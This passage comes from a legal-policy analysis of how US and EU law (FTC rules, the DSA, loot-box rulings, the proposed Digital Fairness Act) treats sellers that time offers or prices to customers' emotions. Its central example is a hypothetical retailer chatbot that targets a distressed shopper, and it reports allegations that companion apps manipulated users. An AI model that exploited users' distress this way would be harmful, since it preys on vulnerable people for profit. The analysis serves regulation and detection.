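The FTC's click-to-cancel rule never took effect because a federal appeals court struck it down on 8 July 2025, six days before companies had to comply. The FTC had not published a preliminary analysis of the rule's effects, which it must do when a rule would affect the economy by more than $100 million. Covington's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC Negative Option Rule* (2025) cites a statute that lets a court set aside a rule when the agency has failed entirely to prepare such an analysis. The judges wrote that they "certainly do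 not endorse the use of unfair and deceptive practices", as quoted in NutraIngredients' *FTC's Click-to-Cancel Rule blocked by court* (2025).

The FTC restarted its negative option rulemaking on 11 March 2026 and took comments until 13 April, according to Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026). Its notice contained no draft text. Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the agency asked whether it needed a new rule or could rely on education, guidance and existing statutes.

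ROSCA still applies. In October 2026 the FTC, Utah and Nevada sued a contact lens retailer over its refill subscriptions, partly under ROSCA, according to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026). New York City has adopted its own click-to-cancel rules, according to Bode's *click to cancel* (2026).

If an FTC rule on emotional targeting had a large enough economic effect, it would need the same analysis. The agency could count complaints and unwanted charges for subscriptions, but for emotional targeting it would have to estimate how many purchases depend on sellers reading buyers' moods. No published experiment has measured that.

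### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

European law has a general ban on dark patterns, but with large exceptions. Article 25 of the DSA forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users or otherwise seriously impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban doesn't apply to practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR already covers, and it exempts most micro and small businesses.

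Article 25, like the DSA's advertising ban, probably doesn't cover the home-goods retailer, because the retailer isn't an online platform. Amazon's marketplace is an online platform, but if its chatbot timed a mattress offer for a customer's distress, the offer would be a commercial practice, so the directive would apply instead. Because of this exception, Article 25 doesn't cover most selling and applies mainly to users' other decisions, such as whether to trust an account or report a post.

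In December 2025, for example, the European Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, ordering X, formerly Twitter, to pay €120 million for several breaches, including the deceptive design of its blue checkmark. The mark looked like proof of identity, but users could buy it without X meaningfully checking who they were. Two months earlier, the Commission had preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram used dark patterns in their tools for reporting illegal content. In both cases, officials could see the design by opening the service.

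### Companion apps

With companion apps, the disputed influence is often in the conversation itself. In January 2025 three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the FTC to investigate Replika, one of the apps in De Freitas and colleagues' audit of manipulative goodbyes. They alleged that its companions sent intimate messages early on to build attachment, and that the app promoted paid upgrades during emotionally or sexually charged conversations. This is close to the midnight case, because the seller allegedly chose a moment of strong feeling to ask for money. The FTC doesn't have to act on the complaint.

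In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about their companion chatbots. It asked how they earned money from users' engagement, how they turned users' messages into replies and how they tested for harm, especially to children. Luka, the company behind Replika, did not receive an order. The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. Such a study normally leads to a report, and any penalty would require a separate case.

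Italy's data-protection authority moved faster. In February 2023 it ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million. Although the authority was worried about the app's influence on users' moods, it based the fine on Luka's failure to identify a legal basis for processing data, its inadequate privacy notice and its lack of age checks. It could establish these from documents and the sign-up process, without proving that any message had manipulated anyone.

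State governments have since sued over what chatbots say. In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.ai, under consumer-protection law, alleging that its chatbots had exposed children to sexual content and encouraged self-harm. A judge can read such messages in a transcript, but a transcript is less useful for proving that a polite and truthful sales offer came when it did because the customer was sad.

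### The midnight offer under these precedents

American law's protection of the woman shopping for bed linen depends on what the chatbot offers her. If it invents a deadline for a discount, the offer is deceptive whatever her mood, and a copy of that one conversation would be strong evidence. If it signs her up for a free trial of a monthly bedding service without stating the later charges, the seller violates the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), again regardless of her mood.

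A higher price is a closer case. In August 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on retailers that secretly vary prices according to what they think each person will pay. ABC News' *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (2026) reports that these retailers would have to disclose the practice clearly and name the types of data behind it, or risk a charge under the FTC Act. Under this policy, the home-goods retailer could not secretly charge more because of what she had told its chatbot, but it could still charge more if it made those disclosures. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency lacked the power to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances.

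Ferguson reasoned that shoppers who see a listed price expect everyone else to see the same one. This doesn't easily apply to the timing of a recommendation, because few people expect a shop to recommend the same things to everyone at the same moment. If a seller makes a truthful mattress offer at the list price, but makes it sooner because the shopper is upset, the FTC could probably stop it only by treating it as unfair.

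Injury is easier to establish under the FTC's unfairness test than under the AI Act's ban on manipulation. Under the agency's 1980 policy statement, a practice can cause substantial injury by doing a small harm to a large number of people. A retailer's taking $5 from each of a million sad customers could therefore meet the injury requirement.

The main difficulty is showing that the woman could not reasonably have avoided the injury. The FTC accused Epic and Amazon of charging people who did not know they were buying something. The woman knows she is buying a mattress and what it costs, and she presses the button on purpose. The FTC would have to argue that she couldn't avoid an influence she couldn't see while her judgement was impaired. That argument is reasonable, but these settlements give it little support because they concerned charges that customers allegedly had not consented to.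 Even if a court accepted the argument, the FTC would have to prove that her distress caused the offer.

### Proof without a common screen

In the Epic and Amazon cases, the FTC could show a judge the design. It attached copies of Amazon's sign-up page, which changed over the years, but each version looked much the same to thousands of shoppers. A chatbot may write a new reply for every customer and word it differently if the same customer asks again. A copy of the woman's conversation would show what the chatbot offered her, but not what it would have offered if she hadn't mentioned the break-up.

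The retailer's logs could help answer that question. Investigators could compare how soon the mattress offer appeared in conversations where customers mentioned some misfortune with how soon it appeared in the rest. But unhappy customers may also shop later at night or look at different products, so a difference might have another cause. Investigators would also need people or software to decide which customers sounded distressed, and would then be inferring emotions themselves.

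Tests with matched invented customers avoid the first problem, but they take many conversations because the replies vary by chance. Suppose the chatbot offers a mattress to 10% of ordinary test shoppers and 20% of those who mention a break-up. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of conversations needed in each group is roughly

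*n* = 7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²,

where *p* and *q* are the two rates. Here, that gives about 196. If the rates were 10% and 12%, each group would need about 3,800. An authority could automate either test at modest cost, provided the retailer didn't recognise and block the test accounts.

Such tests would show that the chatbot treats distressed people differently, but not that anyone was worse off, because invented customers don't regret their purchases. Invented customers also have no history, so a test account can't easily imitate someone who has confided in a companion app for a year. Investigators may therefore be least able to simulate the users about whom an app has the most information.

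The company's own experiments would be better evidence of harm. Online retailers often run A/B tests, which randomly assign customers to different versions of a service. If the home-goods retailer had tested a chatbot that could respond to personal remarks against one that ignored them, the results might show whether distressed customers bought more mattresses and returned more of them. A company that kept the responsive chatbot after seeing more returns would be in much the same position as Epic after it moved its "Undo" button. But this evidence would exist only if the company had run the test.

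The goal a company gave its chatbot also matters. In its Amazon complaint, the FTC noted that the company judged its Prime department by the number of subscribers, and alleged that an executive told staff not to fix unwanted enrolment unless they could keep that number up. For a chatbot, the equivalent evidence would be its written instructions and whatever its developers rewarded in training. An instruction to raise revenue is not illegal, but combined with test results about distressed customers, it could help show what the company knew. Asking the chatbot why it made an offer would be less useful, because a language model's explanation of its own output may not describe what produced that output.

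Authorities can already demand most of this material if it exists. The FTC can compel companies under investigation to hand over documents and answer questions. In the EU, consumer authorities can require traders to provide relevant data and can make test purchases under a false identity. EU data-protection authorities can obtain access to the personal data a company holds, and the European Commission can require the largest platforms to explain their algorithms.

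The records may not survive until an investigation begins. The FTC's orders require companies to keep them, but only companies it has already acted against. Amazon must keep a copy of "each unique page or screen" in its enrolment and cancellation processes. For a chatbot, where every reply may be unique, a similar requirement could mean keeping every conversation. Epic's order is easier to adapt because it covers A/B tests, research on customers' behaviour and recordings of their sessions.

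A retailer under no such order usually has no general duty to keep its chatbot's old instructions, test results or earlier versions. From December 2027 the AI Act will require automatic logs from high-risk systems, but reading mood from a customer's words alone doesn't make a system high-risk. The GDPR also bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, so a careful retailer would delete a message about a break-up fairly soon. But a company can keep the chatbot's instructions, its training goals and the overall results of an experiment without identifying any customer, so that limit doesn't apply to them.

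## What the loot-box rulings decided

Regulators have already dealt with loot boxes, which critics said exploited excitement and loss of control. A loot box is a paid video-game item whose contents depend on chance. In a football game, for instance, a player buys a sealed pack and learns only on opening it whether it holds a star or a footballer he already has. Authorities could treat the sale as gambling, which needs a licence, or as a consumer transaction, which has to be fair. Sellers' use of emotion-reading AI raises a similar question about which body of law should apply.

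### The Belgian test

In late 2017, players protested against the paid loot boxes planned for *Star Wars Battlefront II*, and its publisher, Electronic Arts (EA), removed them shortly before the launch. The Belgian Gaming Commission then examined that game and three others. *Research Report on Loot Boxes* (Naessens, 2018) sets out the Commission's four-part test: a game, a wager, a possible win or loss, and chance.

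Belgian law defines all four elements broadly. Opening a loot box counts as a game in its own right, even within a larger game. Virtual currency counts as a wager if players can buy it with real money. A purely decorative costume counts as a win if players value it. Chance need only play a secondary part. In FIFA 18, a pack cost 100 to 700 points, at about €0.99 per 100 points. Packs sometimes contained a worthless duplicate, which Naessens counted as a lost wager.

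He concluded that FIFA 18, Overwatch and Counter-Strike: Global Offensive were offering illegal gambling. Battlefront II was not, because players could no longer pay for its boxes. Operators risked up to five years in prison and fines of up to €800,000 for a first offence, and double that if the victim was a minor.

Naessens also described something close to emotional asymmetry. Game companies can record how players behave, what they spend and how they move the cursor, and could use those records to decide what each player's next box contains. Players can't record anything comparable about the companies. Naessens warned that such "behaviour-related" generators could manipulate players on a large scale. He had no evidence that any of the four games used one, and neither EA nor Blizzard, the maker of Overwatch, answered his questions about how their boxes worked.

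The warning did not change the result. Naessens reasoned that even if a company picked the contents by studying the player, the player couldn't predict them, so for him they would still be a matter of chance. Under the Belgian test, a box with truly random contents and a box adjusted to its buyer's weaknesses are equally illegal.

### The whole game or just the box

The Dutch gambling regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit (2019), also decided that FIFA's packs were unlicensed gambling and ordered EA to remove them or pay €250,000 a week. According to AKD's *Loot boxes are legal in the Netherlands* (2022), a district court agreed because players could open packs without playing a football match.

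On 9 March 2022 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, annulled the penalty. Dutch law defines a game of chance as one in which chance picks the winners and the participants generally can't exert a predominant influence. The court held that the packs weren't a separate game, so that definition couldn't apply to them. According to Mein-MMO's *FIFA 22*, the court reasoned that players earned most packs by playing, and that the packs added an element of chance to a game that required skill. Players did sell their winnings on a black market, but usually as whole accounts. Within four months, six parties in the Dutch parliament submitted a motion for stricter rules and a possible ban, according to Clifford Chance's *The ultimate loot drop* (2022).

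Austrian players sued to get their money back, and at first some of them won. One court ordered Sony, which sold the points used to buy packs, to refund €338.26, according to Lewis Silkin's *Out of the box thinking*. The court reasoned that what players won had financial value because they could resell it. DLA Piper's *Unboxing the mystery of loot boxes* reports that a Vienna appeal court also classified the packs as gambling.

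Austria's Supreme Court (Oberster Gerichtshof) rejected that view on 18 December 2025 and repeated its reasoning on 28 January 2026 in *TE OGH 2026/1/28 4Ob82/25z* (2026). The claimant in the January case had spent €5,521.93 on points over more than six years. Austrian law defines gambling as a game whose result depends exclusively or predominantly on chance. The judges assessed FIFA's Ultimate Team mode as a whole, because players buy packs inside it and can officially use the contents only there. They called it a mixed game, in which a skilled player with a weaker team can beat a less skilled player with a better one. The claimant had to prove that chance predominated but did not do so.

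| Ruling | What the authority assessed | Part that chance must play | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2018 | The paid box | Secondary is enough | Gambling in three of four games |
| Netherlands, 2022 | FIFA packs as part of the game | Players can't exert a predominant influence | Not gambling |
| Austria, 2025 and 2026 | FIFA's Ultimate Team mode, including packs | Exclusive or predominant | Not gambling |

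In *TE OGH 2026/2/20 4Ob185/25x* (2026), the Oberster Gerichtshof dismissed another claim, for €17,289.04, because it had already settled the question. But DLA Piper's *Supreme Court shifts the playing field* (2026) stresses that courts must still judge each game's design separately, so a loot box in a game that involves little skill could still be gambling.

The rulings in the three countries differed on how much chance gambling requires and whether to assess the loot box separately from the game. None of them depended on how the player felt when he paid. A bored player and a desperate one who buy the same pack are in the same legal position, whether or not the company knows which is which. That knowledge might even help the company, because Austrian judges define chance as requiring some condition outside the control of the people involved. A company that deliberately chose each pack's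 contents to suit what it knew about the buyer could argue that the contents did not depend on chance.

### An argument about agitation

The claimant in the January case tried to use the rule against usury, an existing rule in Austrian contract law that does take emotion into account. It makes a contract void if three conditions hold: what one side gives is strikingly out of proportion to what it gets; that side missed the disparity because of a weakness such as inexperience, a predicament or emotional agitation; and the other side exploited the weakness, at least negligently.

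The claimant argued that the game agitated its users so much that they spent heavily on packs, but he raised this only in his final appeal, which was too late. The judges added that the evidence would not have been enough anyway. The lower courts had found that the game played a special animation and music when a pack contained a rare footballer, and the judges refused to infer agitation from that.

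The woman shopping for bed linen at midnight would have better evidence on that point, because she told the chatbot what had happened to her. A distress score in the retailer's records would also help her prove negligence. But she would probably lose on the first condition, because the usury rule protects agitated people only when the deal is strikingly overpriced, and a mattress sold at its usual price is not.

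### The Genshin Impact settlement

The FTC relied on consumer protection law, which did not require it to decide whether loot boxes were gambling. In January 2025 it announced a settlement with Cognosphere, the company behind Genshin Impact, a free fantasy game that sells random prizes. The FTC accused the company of misleading players about their odds of winning rare prizes and the prizes' real cost. Players paid through several layers of virtual currency, which made the price hard to work out.

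Cognosphere agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case, so no court tested the FTC's claims. The company may not sell loot boxes to children under 16 without a parent's consent, must disclose the odds and the exchange rates between its currencies, and must let players buy the boxes directly with real money. According to Graphic Policy's *Genshin Impact game developer will be banned from selling lootboxes to teens* (2025), the company said that "many of the FTC's allegations are inaccurate".

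Part of the complaint concerned what the company knew about its players. The FTC alleged that Cognosphere collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, and shared identifiers with analytics firms and advertisers to track players' progress and purchases. But the alleged offence was the missing consent, so if parents had agreed, the company could have studied the same children just as closely without breaking the consent rule.

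The commissioners voted 5–0 to bring the case, but Melissa Holyoak and the current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, dissented from three of the five counts. The settlement is therefore an uncertain guide to what the FTC would do about loot boxes today, and an even less certain one to what it would do about emotional targeting.

### Article 15 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act

Article 15 of the European Commission's proposal would give the EU its own rule on loot boxes. Petrov (2026), in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*, reports that it would ban games from selling loot boxes, or items that give paying players an advantage, to anyone under 18. A draft leaked the day before the proposal also included two protections for adults. Every game with paid random rewards would have to publish the odds, according to CriticalPixel's *EU Draft Would Switch Off Loot Boxes for Minors* (2026), and all players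 could switch loot boxes off, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *EU’s draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes* (2026).

Two industry groups called the restrictions on games "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate" (Mobilegamer.biz, 2026). Petrov thinks the biggest open question is how many games would count as aimed at minors. This is hard to settle for a game like FIFA 18, which was rated for ages three and up, although players had to be 16 to register online on a PlayStation. Naessens doubted that anyone enforced that limit.

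Critics can fairly object that the proposal leaves out vulnerable adults. A 19-year-old with a gambling problem would get the same odds table and switch as everyone else. In March, BEUC had asked for a ban on paid loot boxes for players of all ages. That would protect adults with gambling problems while avoiding CIPL's vulnerability paradox, but it would also take loot boxes away from adults who enjoy them and can afford them.

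Unlike disclosure, the switch lets a player act while calm to protect himself later, when he is angry about a defeat. How well this works depends on how quickly he can switch the boxes back on. A one-day delay would probably protect him better than a confirmation button. The same idea could help the woman at midnight if she had told the shop on a happier day not to send her offers late in the evening, but few people would think to do that before they needed it.

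Petschinka and Terharen (2026), both lawyers in Vienna, point in *Lootboxen* to a current rule that comes closer to addressing what the company knows about the player. The DSA bans online platforms from showing minors advertising based on profiling. They argue that many online games count as platforms, and that a special offer based on how a minor plays may count as such advertising even without an advertising label. For adults, the DSA may only require a game to disclose the main criteria behind personalised offers and, if it has enough users, to provide an alternative without profiling.

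They also think that casino-style animations and confusing currencies could together break the DSA's ban on dark patterns, though the ban's exception for commercial practices probably covers loot-box sales.

### What published odds tell the player

Suppose a pack costs €2 and has a 1% chance of containing a star footballer. On average, a player will spend €200 to get one. If he buys 100 packs, his chance of finding at least one star is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For a 95% chance, he would need 299 packs. If the company publishes the odds, a player who had guessed they were one in ten may decide not to buy.

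Suppose the company has learned that this player spends most after a narrow defeat, and shows him the pack at that moment. The odds are still 1%. He can learn about the product from that figure, but not why the offer appeared when it did or what the company knows about him.

Published odds can also conceal a box that adapts to its buyer. If a game gave half its players a 0.4% chance and the other half 1.6%, it could truthfully publish an average of 1%. According to the February judgment, FIFA disclosed minimum probabilities, which would allow a company to give better odds to a player who seemed about to quit. The Austrian courts found no sign of this in FIFA, so they never had to consider a box that adapts to the player. In the January case, they accepted that the algorithm ignored which footballers a player already had and whether he was paying with real money.

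### Loot boxes and problem gambling

Much of the case for regulating loot boxes rests on their link with problem gambling. The gambling-addiction service Fachstelle Glücksspielsucht calls them a gateway to traditional gambling in *Stellungnahme zum OGH-Urteil 6 Ob 228/24h*, its critique of the first Austrian ruling. In 2018 David Zendle and Paul Cairns surveyed 7,422 gamers and found that those with more severe gambling problems spent more on loot boxes. Later studies have mostly found the same.

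Esports Legal News (2026) overstates the correlations by calling them strong. A 2021 meta-analysis of 15 studies by Garea and colleagues found an average of about 0.26, which means that differences in one measure account for roughly 7% of the differences in the other. Most of the studies were also one-time surveys, which can't show whether loot boxes lead people to gamble, people who already gamble like loot boxes, or impulsive people are drawn to both. Gabriel Brooks and Luke Clark followed young adults for six months and found that non-gamblers who had spent money on loot boxes were more likely to take up gambling. This is better evidence that loot boxes lead people to gamble, though impulsiveness could still explain some of the link.

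A regulator may have reason to act whether gambling problems cause higher loot-box spending or result from it, because in both cases the company profits from a weakness. But these studies measured what people spent on a random product. They didn't test whether a company could sell a player more boxes by knowing how he felt, so they can't support a rule on emotional asymmetry.

### Whether companies obeyed

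After the Belgian finding, some large publishers withdrew their paid boxes from the country, but many others did not. The legal researcher Leon Xiao checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium in 2022 and found that 82 still sold random rewards. A review of his study, *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their “ban”*, praises its careful documentation. Anyone could have found these boxes by downloading the games, so the Gaming Commission's difficulty was not in detecting them.

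Companies have a mixed record on disclosing odds too. Xiao and his colleagues found that 64% of the top iPhone games with loot boxes in Britain disclosed the odds, under rules set by the industry and Apple. In China, where the law required disclosure, their earlier study found that 96% did, though players often had to search for the figures. This suggests that a legal duty works better than a voluntary one, but the two countries differ in many other ways, including how much power the state has over game companies.

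### Patents for games that adapt

Companies have at least considered using players' behaviour to sell to them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Feedback to EU Commission Digital Fairness Act* (2025) notes that telemetry, the automatic record of what happens in a game, lets companies collect detailed data on players. Naessens cites a US patent that the publisher Activision obtained in 2017. The system works out which item a player might want, then matches him against a more advanced player who already has it, to encourage him to buy it. It relies on the player's interests and his envy of an opponent, and doesn't need to estimate his mood.

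A patent describes an invention but doesn't prove that anyone used it. Activision said at the time that a research team had filed this one independently of its game studios and that no game contained the system. EA faced a similar suspicion over a patent for adjusting a game's difficulty to keep people playing. In 2020 players sued the company in California, alleging that it secretly adjusted difficulty in FIFA to sell more packs. They dropped the case the next year. EA said it had given them technical information and let them question its engineers.

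Outsiders could not have settled that dispute by playing the game, because a player who keeps losing can't tell whether the software is rigged against him. Naessens had recommended in 2018 that the Gaming Commission's technical staff be able to inspect the random number generators. Such an inspection could show whether a box's contents depend on who opens it. Inspectors would also have to examine the software that offers the boxes to learn whether a player's mood affects the timing of the offers.

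## EU unfair-practices law and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 applies to any trader targeting EU consumers, whether its software reads faces, voices or typed words. It covers selling a loot box just after a narrow defeat, even if the sale is not gambling, and a chatbot's mattress offer, because both are commercial practices. The proposed Digital Fairness Act (DFA) would replace the directive. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the new act would carry over the directive's substance, so the old rules would still matter if it passed.

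### Pressure and misfortune

The directive blacklists some practices as unfair in all circumstances. One is falsely claiming that an offer is about to end, so the home-goods retailer can't invent a midnight deadline, whatever the customer's mood. An authority or court has to assess other practices case by case.

Under the general clause in Article 5, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, the economic behaviour of the average consumer it reaches. Distortion means much the same as in the AI Act's manipulation ban, but an authority doesn't have to show that anyone suffered significant harm. In that respect, the general clause is easier to use against the mattress offer than the AI Act's ban or the American unfairness test.

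Articles 8 and 9 cover aggressive practices, including undue influence. A trader exerts undue influence by exploiting a position of power to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. Relevant factors include timing and whether the trader knowingly exploits a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgement". This wording comes closer to describing the midnight case than anything in the AI Act or the GDPR.

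Undue influence is difficult to establish, though, because it requires pressure. In the 2019 Orange Polska case, a phone company's customers signed contracts while a courier waited. The Court of Justice held that undue influence involves actively forcing the consumer's will through some degree of pressure, and that the courier's presence alone was not enough. His conduct could amount to undue influence if, for example, he warned that any delay would mean worse terms. On that reasoning, a chatbot that keeps repeating that a discount is about to expire applies pressure, but one that makes a single polite offer at a well-chosen moment probably doesn't.

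Advocates of a separate rule could reply that a hidden estimate of a customer's mood is itself a position of power. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive supports them. It treats the commercial use of people's vulnerabilities as a possible form of undue influence, such as when a trader learns that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and times emotional advertisements for that moment. But the guidance doesn't bind the courts, and a judge who followed the Orange Polska ruling would still look for pressure.

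### Compass Banca and the average consumer

In November 2024 the Court of Justice ruled on how rational the average consumer is. Compass Banca, an Italian lender, had offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance. Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, thought this could lead people to believe they couldn't have one without the other. It wanted the bank to leave seven days between the signing of the two contracts. An Italian court asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer was still the perfectly rational person of classical economics, or someone whose choices depend on how a seller frames them.

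The Court of Justice kept the existing average-consumer standard but accepted that constraints "such as cognitive biases" can impair the average consumer's decisions. An authority cannot find a practice unfair just because a bias exists; it has to establish that, in the circumstances, the practice was likely to distort a reasonably careful person's behaviour. Offering a loan and insurance together is therefore not aggressive in itself. But once an authority has found a practice unfair, it may order a reflection period if no milder measure would work as well.

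The ruling could help the woman shopping for bed linen, because an authority would not have to classify her as vulnerable. The authority could argue instead that even a careful person judges a mattress offer badly on the night her partner moves out. The Court did not discuss emotions, but its use of "such as" suggests that constraints other than biases also count. The authority would still need evidence that the offer's timing changed what people bought. The period for reflection would suit her case well, since she would have the night to reconsider if the retailer had to wait until the next day to confirm the order.

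### Whether a break-up or a bad night would count

The end of a six-year relationship could plausibly be a misfortune grave enough to impair judgement, at least that evening. A bad night's sleep alone probably would not qualify, because poor sleep is so common that traders would owe special care to a large share of the population every day. The directive refers to the gravity of the circumstance and its effect on judgement, so a court would have to assess this customer's situation rather than break-ups in general. Her message that she can't sleep would be useful evidence. The court would also have to decide whether a retailer is "aware" of a misfortune that only its chatbot has processed.

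An authority could instead use the rule on vulnerable groups, though the rule's list of vulnerabilities doesn't include heartbreak. The group must also be clearly identifiable, and a retailer could hardly dispute that it was if the retailer's own software had picked out the distressed shoppers.

The general clause offers another way to challenge the practice. It judges a practice directed at a particular group by its effect on the average member of that group, and a mattress offer sent only to customers flagged as distressed is arguably directed at such a group. But if the software is as inaccurate as in the earlier invented example, where only 17% of the flagged shoppers were distressed, the retailer could answer that the average member of the group was calm.

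### Vulnerability through circumstance

Article 5(3) of the proposed DFA would partly settle this question by defining vulnerability by "disability, age, credulity, or any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out, the wording on misfortune and circumstance comes from the current rule on aggressive practices. There, it helps authorities decide whether a trader has used harassment, coercion or undue influence. Article 5(3) would let them judge any sales practice from the position of someone in that situation, even if the trader applied no pressure. This may be the proposal's most useful change for assessing a polite, truthful mattress offer.

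Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. In their view, this writes into law an interpretation that had already developed under the directive.

Domínguez de Olazábal, the EDRi adviser, is less pleased. Under the heading "Apparently, being vulnerable is no longer enough", she argues that financial pressure, exhaustion, distress or loneliness may all change how someone responds to a sales pitch. Her worry is reasonable, because the Commission's guidance already treats vulnerability as dependent on the situation. A court that read the word "gravity" strictly could protect fewer people than the guidance suggests, and loneliness might not qualify.

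### Manipulative interfaces

Article 10 would prohibit traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to materially distort their economic behaviour in some other way. The wording resembles the DSA's ban on dark patterns, but Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, including the home-goods retailer, which the DSA's ban probably does not cover.

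A chatbot is part of a shop's interface, so an authority could argue that a retailer "operates" it manipulatively by letting it time offers for when customers are distressed. The authority would not need to show that the retailer used biometric data, a distress score or a false statement. But the DFA would leave authorities to decide what counts as manipulation in each case. If the chatbot had offered a mattress to a customer who couldn't sleep, for example, the retailer would say that it had only made a product recommendation.

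The proposal would also blacklist ten deceptive designs in Annex I. Domínguez de Olazábal mentions fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions. *Digital Fairness Act* (The Next Web, 2026) adds false claims of low stock and pre-ticked extras. *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (Euronews, 2026) mentions free trials that turn into paid plans without customers noticing. All of these are visible on the screen, unlike the timing of an offer to a customer's mood.

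The Commission could add designs to the list later through a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers the main law gives it. In principle, it could blacklist mood-timed offers without waiting for a new law. Sibony and colleagues support this power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, including practices outside digital selling. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a constitutional dispute, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature. A ban on emotional targeting might well count as an essential element, given how much advertising it could affect.

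### The missing advertising ban

Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling when the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or when the trader uses special-category data. These rules already apply to online platforms under the DSA, and the proposal would extend them to other traders. A distressed adult's protection under Article 12 would depend almost entirely on whether the information about her mood counted as health data. If it did not, the retailer could use it to choose her advertisements.

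Before proposing a law, the Commission compares possible measures in an impact assessment and identifies the option it prefers. According to the blog, the preferred option here included "a ban on personalised advertising exploiting consumers' vulnerabilities more generally", but Article 12 does not contain this broader ban.

The omission is surprising because emotional targeting was part of the project from early on. In 2024 the Commission's president asked Michael McGrath, the incoming commissioner for consumer protection, to tackle online profiling, especially where companies exploit consumers' vulnerabilities. The 2025 public consultation also raised the subject, and Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* lists "emotional or financial distress" among the vulnerabilities whose use in advertising concerned the Commission.

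The blog gives no reason for the change. The closest thing to an explanation is a Commission official's remark to journalists that personalised advertising remained a "lawful business model" (Stroebele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*), but the official was describing what Article 12 still allows, not why the broader ban was dropped. Concern for business models influenced the proposal's rules on addictive features, so it may have influenced this change too. The Commission may also have thought that the general clause already covers the practice, or that a ban would raise CIPL's vulnerability paradox.

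Even without the ban, an authority could challenge emotional advertising under Article 5, Article 10 or the rules on aggressive practices. But any breach of the DFA's new digital rules would automatically be unfair under Article 5(4)(c). With the broader ban, an authority would have had to prove that an advertisement exploited a vulnerability. Without it, the authority will usually have to show that the advertisement manipulated consumers or distorted their decisions. Domínguez de Olazábal blames this sort of complex assessment for weak enforcement. Companies may also cite the omission as a sign that the Commission meant to permit such advertising, though Parliament and the Council will decide the final text.

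How much consumers have lost depends on how the Commission would have worded the ban. If it had applied only when the trader knew with reasonable certainty that a consumer was vulnerable, many companies that target people by mood might have fallen outside it anyway.

### What a company knows "with reasonable certainty"

Article 13, on personalised pricing, does protect vulnerable adults. It would forbid a trader from setting prices through profiling in a way "reasonably likely to cause harm" if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. If the chatbot quoted the woman a higher price because of her distress, an authority would have to establish each of those elements, but it would not have to show that the harm was significant, which the AI Act requires.

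The knowledge requirement is stricter than the current directive's rule on vulnerable groups, which requires only that the trader could reasonably have foreseen the effect. The proposal doesn't set a percentage for "reasonable certainty". The table shows what different interpretations would require of software that, as in the earlier example, identifies 40 of the 50 distressed shoppers among 1,000.

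| Share of flagged shoppers who must be distressed | Calm shoppers the software may flag by mistake, out of 950 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 40 | 4.2% |
| At least 75% | 13 | 1.4% |
| At least 90% | 4 | 0.4% |

The software in the example wrongly flagged 190 calm shoppers, a false-alarm rate of 20%, so it would fail even the loosest of these tests. The retailer could truthfully say that it didn't know whether any flagged customer was distressed. It might still make money from the estimates by quoting flagged customers a high price and offering a discount to those who hesitated. Article 13 could therefore let a company defend itself by proving that its software is inaccurate, as the sceptics of emotion inference warned. It would also give the company a reason not to improve the software or check its results.

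The woman's message is stronger evidence than a score, because anyone who read it would be reasonably certain that her partner had left. But nobody at the retailer read it, and the retailer could argue that a company doesn't know everything its software processes. That defence seems weak when the software uses the message to set a price, because the company chose to let it. The retailer might do better to argue that it knew about the break-up but not that her judgement was impaired. That argument would be harder to make if its software had also given her a high distress score.

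The assurance that traders need not process extra data to identify vulnerable customers protects a retailer that does not try to read its customers' emotions, but it should not protect one that already calculates distress scores, because that retailer would need no extra data. A language model that responds to distress without recording it is harder to classify. Tests with invented customers could show that the model quotes higher prices to people who mention a break-up, but the retailer might still deny knowing that any particular customer was vulnerable. Once an authority had shown the retailer these results, though, it could hardly claim not to know what its chatbot was doing.

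None of these provisions depends on whether the customer can read the seller's emotions. The retailer's knowledge matters under Article 13 only as a condition for banning a harmful price. If the retailer estimated a customer's mood but charged her the usual price, the emotional asymmetry alone would not breach Article 13.

### Addictive features and the off switch

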